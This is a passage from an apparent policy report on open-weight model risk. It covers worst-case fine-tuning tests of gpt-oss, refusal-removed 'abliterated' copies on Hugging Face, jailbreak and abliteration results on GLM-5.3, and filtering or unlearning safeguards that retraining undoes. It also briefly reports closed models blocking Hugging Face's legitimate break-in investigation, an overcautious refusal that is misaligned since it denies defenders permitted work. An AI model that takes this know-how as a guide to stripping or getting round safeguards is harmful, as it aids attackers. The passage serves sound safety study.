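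Meta trained Glimmer partly by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the predictions of a larger one, in this case Muse Spark. Some of what made Muse Spark high risk could in principle have passed to Glimmer along with the useful skills, so Meta was right to assess Glimmer separately rather than assume it was safe because it was small.

Meta also said that Glimmer did not count as "Frontier AI" under its framework, which is reasonable by the standards of August 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gave it 35 on an index that combines many benchmarks, well below the 57 of Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.2. But Llama 4 Maverick, which the Future of Life Institute had called a frontier model 13 months earlier, scored 14. The frontier moves every few months, while the skill needed to make a particular pathogen stays about the same, so a model can drop out of a definition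 based on the frontier without becoming any less dangerous.

On 15 October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* describes as an open-weight version of Muse Spark. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training because people can modify open-weight models and run them on their own. Meta said the model had met its release criteria.

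The open version of Muse Spark came about six months after the closed one. Z.ai also held back the weights of GLM-5.3 before publishing them. Such a delay lets a developer see how people misuse a model while it can still cut off their access. In its framework, Meta also promises an updated safety report when a model moves from closed to open release.

If Muse Spark Open has the chemical and biological skills that Meta found in April, the update has to show that the safeguards in its weights keep the risk moderate even after someone retrains it. Extra refusal training alone is unlikely to do that. The case is much easier to make if Meta removed some of those skills before publishing, and testers could check the removal by trying to train the skills back in.

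Hardware is also less of a barrier to running such a model than it was. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, more than R1, but uses only 42 billion at a time. This design, called a mixture of experts, sends each piece of text through a few specialised parts of the model. It reduces computation but not memory, because the computer still has to hold all the weights, as *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) explains of Maverick. Meta says that two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold Muse Spark Open's weights. Retraining a model that size takes far more equipment, but an attacker can download a copy that someone else has retrained.

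### Qwen and Kimi K2.5

Alibaba's Qwen models matter partly because so many people build on them, as DeepSeek did for some of its small models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted which model families appear in scientific papers. Among papers that used only one family, Qwen's share reached 22.0% in 2026, while Llama's fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%. Research use is only a rough guide to how many companies build products on a model, but it shows the direction of change.

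In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that Alibaba had fully released the weights of its Qwen3 family, which the institute classed as non-frontier, without tamper-resistant safeguards. It noted that Z.ai's GLM-4.6 also lacked such safeguards.

Testing a base model this popular helps the many people who build on it, if the testing is done well. Under Meta's framework, a Meta model with minor modifications is presumed to have the same risk level as the original. Similarly, a company that fine-tunes Qwen for customer service inherits Qwen's abilities, including any dangerous ones. If Alibaba has published a good assessment, the company can start from it. Otherwise the company has to assess the model itself, and a small firm building a chatbot will rarely have biosecurity experts.

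Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a much larger model. Its model card, *Kimi K2.5*, lists a trillion weights, of which the model uses 32 billion at a time, and compares its scores with those of GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. Moonshot was plainly trying to compete with the best closed models of the day. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) states that the model came without a safety evaluation.

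Meta's Muse Spark report compares Muse Spark with three Chinese models on social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access. Muse Spark, Meta's closed flagship, scored 57.3, only slightly above Kimi K2.5 at 54.0. Qwen3 scored 47.2 and DeepSeek V3 scored 41.2.

Meta chose open models for this comparison because the closed models, which it could reach only through interfaces with defences around them, refused too often to give useful scores. An attacker could avoid such defences by downloading Kimi K2.5. But this is one test of one kind of harm, run by a competitor, and it gives little evidence about whether Kimi K2.5 could help with a pathogen.

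### When a developer publishes no tests

A developer that reports no dangerous-capability tests may still have run some. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, allowed for this in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. He wrote that when Meta or DeepSeek release an open-weight model, they do not stop "in any way visible to us" to ask what malicious fine-tuning could do.

Companies run tests that they don't publish. Meta wrote that it had extensively evaluated whether its assistant follows its content rules, but it left the numbers out of the Muse Spark report. It also kept some details of its safeguards secret to avoid weakening them. A report's date may not show when the tests were run. The Muse Spark report is dated 20 days after the model's launch, but Meta says it ran the tests before deployment. DeepSeek's late summary of its R1 safety tests also leaves it unclear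 when the company ran them.

However, a developer with reassuring results has good reasons to publish them. OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss as an attacker might before releasing it, and published the reassuring results. How much we can infer from a developer's silence depends on how often developers that test also publish.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 developers release open-weight models and half of them test for dangerous capabilities. If 80% of those that test publish something about their tests, 60 developers stay silent, and 50 of those 60 (83%) did no testing. If only 20% publish, 90 developers stay silent, and 50 of those 90 (56%) did no testing. In the second case, silence is weak evidence that a developer did no testing, because 50% of all the developers did none.

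A private test can be as good as a public one for deciding whether to release a model. A company that finds something alarming can hold the weights back without telling anyone. But once the weights are out, a private result doesn't help the hospital choosing a model, the firm building on it or the government agency deciding what to examine first. They have to repeat the tests or make their decisions without the results.

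Outsiders also can't find weaknesses in a test they have never seen. Meta stated in April that it had not considered malicious fine-tuning, so anyone assessing Muse Spark Open in October knew to ask for results from a malicious fine-tuning test.

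## gpt-oss: testing a model as an attacker could retrain it

OpenAI ran a malicious fine-tuning test before it published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight reasoning models, on 5 August 2025. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion weights and fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe trying to make this model as dangerous as they could and then measuring what it could do. This is a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which evaluators retrain a model to estimate what an attacker could get from its weights.

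### Why a test of the released model falls short

Developers of earlier open-weight models estimated possible harm by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this rate applies only to the released version, which an attacker can change.

One of the biology tests asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score roughly 20%. The released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer, but after retraining it scored higher than the experts. The first score reflected the model's refusal training and didn't measure what it knew.

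OpenAI tried two things that an attacker might do. First, it trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model still answered difficult science questions about as well as before. Second, it trained one version to be better at biology, with access to web browsing, and another to be better at cybersecurity, using hacking exercises. It did not train a version for AI self-improvement, the third area it tracks, because it thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous there and would remain so after a little more training.

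The imagined attacker has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI used its best training methods, which few real attackers could match.

### What the retrained models could do

OpenAI compared the retrained models with o3, one of its closed models, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability in both fields. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

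The table combines results from Wallace and colleagues with expert scores from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss and the experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on creating a threat | 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Knowledge that specialists rarely write down | 80% | Below | 1 point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
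| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The one-point lead over o3 is best read as a tie. The model card, which covers the final release version, ranks o3 first on that test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives o3's lead as 1.2 points.

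SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing. SecureBio also did a wider assessment, which included hands-on attempts to misuse the model, and found that it was less reliable than o3 and gave less thorough answers.

Retraining improved cybersecurity performance much less. On professional-level hacking challenges, the retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was small enough to be noise. OpenAI also tested models on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model attempts a multi-step attack. No model completed any of them unaided.

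Much of the improvement in biology had come from removing refusals and adding a browser, but the original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and browsing helped with only 4% of them. The model mostly failed because of ordinary mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools or abandoning a promising approach too early.

### How outside reviewers changed the test

OpenAI showed its method to SecureBio, METR (a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, including 9 of the urgent ones.

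Their comments on lab protocols probably mattered most. METR (2025), in its account of the review, explains that o3 had beaten the experts on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except the one on published protocols, so a model's score on that test might decide whether OpenAI called it High. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so it corrected the test and ran every model again. It also gave gpt-oss more practice at finding errors in protocols, which strengthened the simulated attack where the model was weakest. A new test used unpublished protocols, so a model could not have found the answers online.

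OpenAI considered only those recommendations from reviewers that it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

METR also asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see how gpt-oss scored without knowing what score would have stopped the release.

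### The argument for publishing gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release the model, a decision that also took other evidence into account. The argument their results support has two premises:

1. Even after a capable attacker retrains it, gpt-oss stays below High in biology and cybersecurity.
2. Publishing gpt-oss adds little to what people can already get from other open-weight models.
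3. So the extra harm from publishing it is small enough to accept.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and accepted the first premise. That premise is well supported for cybersecurity, where even o3 was far below the High capability threshold. OpenAI tried several other ways to raise the model's hacking scores, and none added more than four percentage points.

The margin below the High threshold was much smaller in biology. METR describes o3 as close to that threshold, and the retrained gpt-oss was close to o3. By then OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their tools simple, so a better attack might have produced a more capable model.

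One result suggests that OpenAI's testing missed little. OpenAI had removed hazardous material from gpt-oss's original training data and cut back several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained on twice as much biology data. An attacker who restored the missing data might therefore gain little, although OpenAI did not test this.

No test of this kind can fully establish the first premise. If OpenAI had pushed gpt-oss past the threshold, it would have known that an attacker could do the same. Its failure to do so is weaker evidence that an attacker would fail too, because someone else might succeed with a different method. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

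The second premise rests on an uneven comparison. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and a browser, but in most of the tests the rival open models had neither. The results therefore understate what an attacker could get from the rivals, so when a rival still matched gpt-oss, OpenAI could be fairly confident that the rival was at least as capable. At least one rival came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. The exception was the test on unpublished protocols, where gpt-oss beat all three rivals even before retraining.

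Test scores also don't show how easy a model is to run or retrain, which Wallace and colleagues list among the factors they did not measure. R1 has almost six times as many weights as gpt-oss-120b, so a person with one good graphics processor might be able to use gpt-oss-120b but not R1, even if both can provide much the same information.

### The rising baseline

The second premise became easier to defend during OpenAI's testing because other developers released new open models, not because gpt-oss became safer. At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, which the retrained model generally beat. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. It then concluded that these two were advanced enough that gpt-oss would not significantly raise the level of biological capability in open models.

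A series of small increases can eventually take open-weight models past a danger threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test of dangerous biological skill has a maximum score of 100, High begins at 60, and the best open-weight model scores 50. If four developers then each release a model that scores 3 points more than the last, the fourth model scores 62 and is past the threshold.

| Release | Best open model before | New model | Added by this release | Added since the start |
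|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 53 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 53 | 56 | 3 | 6 |
| Third | 56 | 59 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth | 59 | 62 | 3 | 12 |

Each release adds only 3 points, but the fourth model is past the threshold. A developer that also insists on the first premise would stop there, if its measurements are precise enough. Some of OpenAI's results had margins of error several points wide, and with such margins the third model might already be High.

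If the fourth developer publishes anyway, a fifth developer with a model at 63 has a harder choice. Its model fails the first premise, but withholding it would deny attackers only one point of extra capability, so the developer could reasonably argue that doing so achieves almost nothing. Preventing the problem required acting earlier, when each step still looked harmless.

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or even Critical capability without any one release standing out, and they ask developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the combined effect of past releases should change their threshold for the next one. The fourth release in the table adds 12 points when measured against a fixed baseline from before the first release.

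Newer open models have raised the baseline well above gpt-oss. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, describes the model as competitive with larger ones such as GLM-5.2. A developer that compares its release with models like these can claim that a model much more capable than gpt-oss adds little risk.

### What the test could not cover

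OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the methods it had in the summer of 2025, but people can keep working on the weights for years. Wallace and colleagues name several things that might improve the results, including software that divides a task among several agents, specialised hacking tools and combinations with other models. Better agent software could help a good deal in cybersecurity, because many of the model's failures came from poor time management and clumsy tool use.

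Cheaper computing would help attackers too. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. That many attempts would probably expose an attacker on a live network, but a well-funded group searching a copy of some software for flaws could make them without being noticed.

The test also left out anyone with more resources than the imagined attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from the improved model and skip the most expensive step, even though the start-up may mean no harm.

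### Who has repeated the test

Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, call worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open release. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise recommends checking how a model performs after hostile fine-tuning.

Published examples are much harder to find than recommendations. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) comes close. It covers models built for biological data and assumes that attackers will fine-tune the weights.

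Other developers have published different kinds of evidence. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used tests of chemical and biological knowledge to conclude that publishing a coding model was unlikely to add catastrophic risk. Knowledge tests reveal more than refusal rates, but they measure the worst case only if someone retrains the model first. The summary of Reflection AI's report still gives a refusal rate as its main safety figure. Beam declined or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests.

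Even if more developers adopt the test, their results may be hard to compare. Zhang found that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague or unstated, and proposed that they specify six attributes before testing, including the attacker's skill, money and time. OpenAI did state a budget, but when developers don't, one that spent a thousand dollars on retraining could make the same claim as one that spent a million.

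## Copies with refusals removed on model hubs

OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and kept it private. More than a thousand accounts on Hugging Face have removed the refusals from other open-weight models and published the modified copies. They usually label them "uncensored" or "abliterated", a word that combines "ablation" and "obliteration". An attacker who finds a suitable copy can skip removing the refusals, which was the first step of the attack that OpenAI simulated.

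### Why refusals are easy to remove

A model learns most of what it knows in a long first stage of training. Developers add refusals in a much shorter stage near the end, which changes how the model responds to certain requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place. People can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model or by editing its weights directly.

Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals can be cheap. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite a study in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, for less than $200 of computing. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards, so a company could publish a less guarded model without meaning to. Researchers are working on safeguards that would survive retraining.

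### Counting the copies

Two studies have counted uncensored models on Hugging Face. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from about 1,200 known uncensored models and traced how other models and datasets derived from one another. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) searched for telltale keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything that 15 prolific publishers had posted.

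| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Publication dates | March 2022 to March 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| What they counted | Models without effective safeguards | Models with safeguards removed, copies of them, and some harmful datasets |
| Total | 11,598 | 12,360 |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Check on the results | Tested 84 of the models | No human check |

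Lin and colleagues used a broader definition that included models that never had any refusals to remove, so the similar totals don't mean that growth stopped in 2025. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort its search results and did not measure how often GPT-5 was wrong. Its total counts repositories, the folders in which a hub stores a model's files, and many of them hold copies of the same model. Only 3,471 held original modified models.

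Most refusal-removed copies probably have a small audience. 10a Labs gives no download counts. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, but only about 8% of the models had more than 10,000, and the top ten accounted for roughly 47% of the total. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had nearly 20 million downloads and is one of the models that never had refusals.

At least 1,055 accounts had published a modified model by March 2026, and 61% of them had published only one. Some publishers work for paying customers. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored model from Eric Hartford, who makes the Dolphin models. Other accounts then repackaged that model 73 times.

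About 89 new modified models appeared each month until November 2025, and about 338 a month after that. 10a Labs attributes the jump to a new tool that automated work that had required some knowledge of a model's internals. But the tool accounted for only a little over half of the new models, so either other methods grew as well or some publishers used it without saying so.

Over the whole period, 57% of the repositories derived from Western models, above all Llama, and 38% from Chinese ones, mostly Qwen. The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed close to half. 10a Labs thinks publishers chose Qwen because so many people already used it. About 41% of all repositories held models with between 3 and 8 billion weights, which are small enough to run on a laptop and far from the frontier. The totals are better evidence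 that removing refusals has become routine than that much dangerous capability is in circulation.

### How one modification reaches many users

Most people who use a modified model did not make it. Once someone publishes one, other users compress it by storing each weight with less precision. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision and about 4 after heavy compression. In tests by Lin and colleagues, compression did little to restore refusals. The models answered 72% of harmful requests before compression and 68% after.

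10a Labs found that other accounts had repackaged each original modified model 2.4 times on average. One publisher's 192 models had led to about 1,800 compressed copies. Three accounts had made 52% of all the compressed copies. The largest of them takes requests from the public, so a person with no knowledge of machine learning can ask for a version that suits their computer.

Compression helps less with near-frontier models because they are so big. The compression that shrinks an 8-billion-weight model to 4 gigabytes would still leave R1 at more than 330 gigabytes. Someone without the hardware to run a model that large needs a company to run it for them, and one started doing so for GLM-5.3 almost immediately.

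### GLM-5.3 before and after modification

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with advanced hacking abilities, in August 2026. Several developers released modified versions within days, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that a start-up called Abliteration launched its own version on 31 August. Customers can use it through a web browser, so they don't need the skill to modify GLM-5.3 or the hardware to run it.

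In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Kumari reports that the official model refused a plainly malicious request, but engaged 64% of the time when the testers claimed that the work was authorised and 92% of the time with another simple technique. A copy that the team had modified to remove refusals engaged in every case.

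The team also tested GLM-5.3 on three benchmarks of harmful requests. Before modification, it refused more than 90% of the requests. Afterwards it refused about 3% on one benchmark and 2% on another, while its general scientific ability stayed broadly the same. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives a different figure of 6% for the modified GLM-5.3, and 14% for a modified version of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. The 6% might be an average over all three benchmarks, in which case the modified GLM-5.3 refused about 13% on the third.

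DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı*, a Turkish news report, adds that the team had no previous experience with the method and spent about $4,400 on computing. If 1,000 people used the resulting copy, that would be about $4.40 each. Most would-be attackers could not modify a large model themselves, but this matters fairly little if one person who can is willing to share the result.

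Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that open ones are unsafe. Fasano and colleagues write that the techniques they used on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with safeguards. But nobody outside Anthropic can edit Claude's weights, so the comparison reflects how each company distributes its models as well as how carefully it trains them.

Researchers with no such stake have found large drops in refusals too. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to a sample of models and counted every response that contained no known refusal phrase:

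| Method of removing refusals | Answered before | Answered after |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | 21% | 78% |
| Editing the weights directly | 13% | 68% |

These modified models still refused a fair number of requests, so many published copies are probably less compliant than the one Anthropic made. An answer without a refusal phrase can still be useless. Lin and colleagues partly addressed this by having two AI models grade the answers for harmfulness. The uncensored models averaged above 4 out of 5, but that grade doesn't show that an answer would work in practice.

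### Who benefits from a model that doesn't refuse

Some people have good reasons to want a model with its refusals removed. Security staff do many of the things attackers do, such as taking malware apart or writing an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real, and a cautious model may refuse to help. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed Claude models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. It then used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. CBS News does not say that anyone had removed those models' refusals, but the case shows that refusals can hinder defenders investigating a break-in.

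SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that the company's co-founder presents the service as a way for defenders to "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. Some security companies value such models for advanced red-teaming, while others would rather fine-tune existing ones. Abliteration offers customers optional moderation, but it had no robust identity checks at launch, so it could not reliably tell a defender from a criminal. It could still add such checks or close an account.

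Plenty of evidence shows that people build harmful tools on uncensored models. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that used or recommended these models. It classified 411 of the projects (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware. The rest could serve harmless or harmful ends. A project's description shows what its maker intended but not whether it ever worked on a victim. Most of the projects also seem obscure, with an average of about seven "stars", which GitHub users give to show approval.

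Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications, already in use, that ran on uncensored models. Their uses included help with hacking and erotic role-play, some of which involved the sexual abuse of children. On three underground forums, they found 32 listings related to uncensored models, and experienced users teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for criminal AI services. One such service, WormGPT, reportedly ran on GPT-J, an early open model that had no refusals to remove. Criminals were using open models before removing refusals became common, so not all of this misuse depends on modified copies.

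All of these cases came to light because somebody advertised a tool or published its code. Someone who misuses a model privately does neither. CBS News reports that Anthropic caught people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and that it banned and reported the accounts. If they had put the same questions to a modified model on their own computers, nobody else would have known, so the lack of similar reports about open-weight models offers little reassurance.

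### What a hub can take down

Lin and colleagues consider publishing uncensored models a breach of Hugging Face's content policy. They write that the company did not screen for such models and acted only after users complained. They found that 1,916 of the models (16.5%) carried the warning "Not-For-All-Audience", which does not remove the files from the site.

Removing the files does more, but it doesn't delete copies stored elsewhere. An account and its 936 compressed models disappeared from Hugging Face some time after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs does not say who removed the account or why, but reports that copies of the account's models persist elsewhere. A third of the models that Lin and colleagues identified had already spread to five other hubs, which Hugging Face does not control.

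10a Labs argues that supply is most concentrated at the compression step, which a few accounts mostly handle. Closing the three largest would affect far more users than closing the accounts of three typical publishers of modified models. But much of the three accounts' work is automated, so others could probably take it over. One of the three has also converted more than 26,000 models, very few of them uncensored, and closing it would remove a convenient source for people who use the rest of those models.

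Making copies harder to find could still reduce casual use. In 10a Labs' data, the number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, months before the surge in modified models. Ollama, a service that lets people install a model with one command, was growing at the same time. The timing doesn't prove that easier installation caused the increase in applications, but it suggests that convenience matters more to many users than having another few thousand models. An extra hour of searching would deter a determined attacker much less than a casual user.

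### One tested model, many versions in use

By September 2026, the official GLM-5.3 model, which refused over 90% of harmful requests, shared its name with modified copies that refused hardly any. Toh and Jain argue that a safety evaluation of a released model therefore provides little information about its derivatives, which nobody has to test before people use them.

Refusal rates measured on the original model don't apply to copies with refusals removed, but results from capability tests may. If testers measure what a model can do once it stops refusing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, their results should roughly hold for these copies. They may not hold for derivatives that someone has trained to do more. Lin and colleagues found 413 models whose publishers described them as skilled in offensive cybersecurity. Other publishers merge several models into one, which can produce a mix of abilities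 that none of the original developers tested.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models that people have modified in two or more rounds. Most of these changes probably have nothing to do with removing refusals. But a hospital that downloads such a model can't rely on the refusal rate the original developer measured, even if every change was well meant.

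## Safeguards built into the weights: filtered training data and resistance to retraining

Removing an open-weight model's refusals produces dangerous answers only if the weights contain dangerous knowledge. If a model had never learned how to make a pathogen more infectious, removing its refusals would give an attacker little of use, and its developer would have less need to control who downloads it. Researchers have tried to keep such knowledge out of the weights by leaving hazardous material out of the training data, and to remove it by training finished models to forget it.

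### Filtering biology out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by training several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch. The team came mainly from UK AISI and EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models. They trained one model on all the text and the others on filtered versions of it.

The full filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms that a language model had collected from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. About 92% of documents passed this stage. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, then classified the rest by whether they were actually about hazardous topics. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

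For the main stage of training, the team preferred to remove too much data rather than too little, so they skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word search had flagged, about 8.4% of the total. For the final stage, they filtered one model's data the same way and used the full two-stage filter on another's.

The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons, but did not test whether they could help build a weapon. A model could score 46% on WMDP-Bio just by picking the longest of the four answers, so the team removed questions that other models had answered correctly from the choices alone. In a harder version of the test, where the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance.

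The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, which is encouraging. But all the models were weak for their size, and the team never trained them to work as chatbots or agents, so the tests couldn't detect damage to skills that only a stronger model has.

### How much retraining the models withstood

To simulate an attacker, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text that filtering had removed. The longest attack ran for 10,000 steps and used 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They report that the models resisted up to that point, withstanding more than ten times as much retraining as the best safeguards added after training could. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either.

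O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands more for little extra money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of one such attack at about $50, which they treat as roughly the cost of undoing the filter. A safer reading is that $50 is the cost of an attack the models resisted, so full recovery may cost more, though possibly not enough to stop anyone.

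Good data for retraining may be harder to get than computing power. Producing the WMDP tests and the documents that accompany them cost over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Dangerous material should be harder to collect than the harmless substitutes in WMDP. But if one attacker shares a retrained model, others can use it without paying to retrain their own.

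### When the missing information is in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also built a test of 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. An agent with a search tool could fetch such text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the information is easy to find, a person could look it up without the model. This is true of bare facts, but someone may have the right paper and still not understand it. A filtered model might be able to explain it to them, since filtering is meant to preserve the model's general ability to explain a text.

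Circuit breaking, a method applied after training, stopped models from using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering protected better against several attacks. But none of the defences held when the team both fine-tuned a model and supplied the abstracts, which anyone with the weights can do.

### Why methods applied after training have not lasted

Unlearning tries to suppress chosen knowledge in a finished model without harming the rest. Circuit breaking, a form of unlearning, trains the model so that hazardous text no longer produces the same internal signals. Tamper-resistant training also aims to make a safeguard so hard to remove that an attacker would have to do something closer to training the model again.

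According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred fine-tuning steps, and often in far fewer. Tse and colleagues cite work in which researchers broke leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so the knowledge must have remained in the model after unlearning.

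A common explanation is that these methods, like refusal training, change behaviour only superficially and leave most of the knowledge in place. Some attempts to make deeper changes have damaged the model. O'Brien and colleagues left one prominent tamper-resistance method out of their comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate, and earlier tests had found that it made models less fluent and still resisted fine-tuning poorly.

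The researchers also tried teaching their filtered models false information about biological threats, hoping it would interfere with accurate knowledge. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Newer tests of filtering

Several 2026 studies used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* but trained them at a range of sizes, which shows how filtering might work as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, filtering out individual tokens as well as whole documents.

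The largest model tested had 1.8 billion weights. With token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, it did only as well as one trained with about one thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging if the trend continues, but the largest open-weight models are hundreds of times bigger than this one.

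Maiwald and colleagues got a less reassuring result with protein models, which learn from protein sequences and can predict what a mutation will do. Developers often release these models with open weights. The team removed all viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse on viral proteins but barely affected their performance elsewhere. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance. This took at most $79 of computing, even for the largest model, which has 3 billion weights. The sequences were public, so an attacker would not face the data costs that O'Brien and colleagues hoped would be an obstacle.

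Maiwald and colleagues found that a model needed data on a given family of viruses to predict that family's proteins well. Restricting access to new data on dangerous viruses could therefore make filtering more useful, although this would again require controlling access.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering, also using medicine as the stand-in. After every 50 steps of training on filtered text, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. They then measured how much medical text the model had to be retrained on to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

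The table shows their results for models with about a billion weights. The middle columns give the increase in error on test questions over the unfiltered model, before any retraining. A higher number means the model did worse.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 million |
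| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 million |

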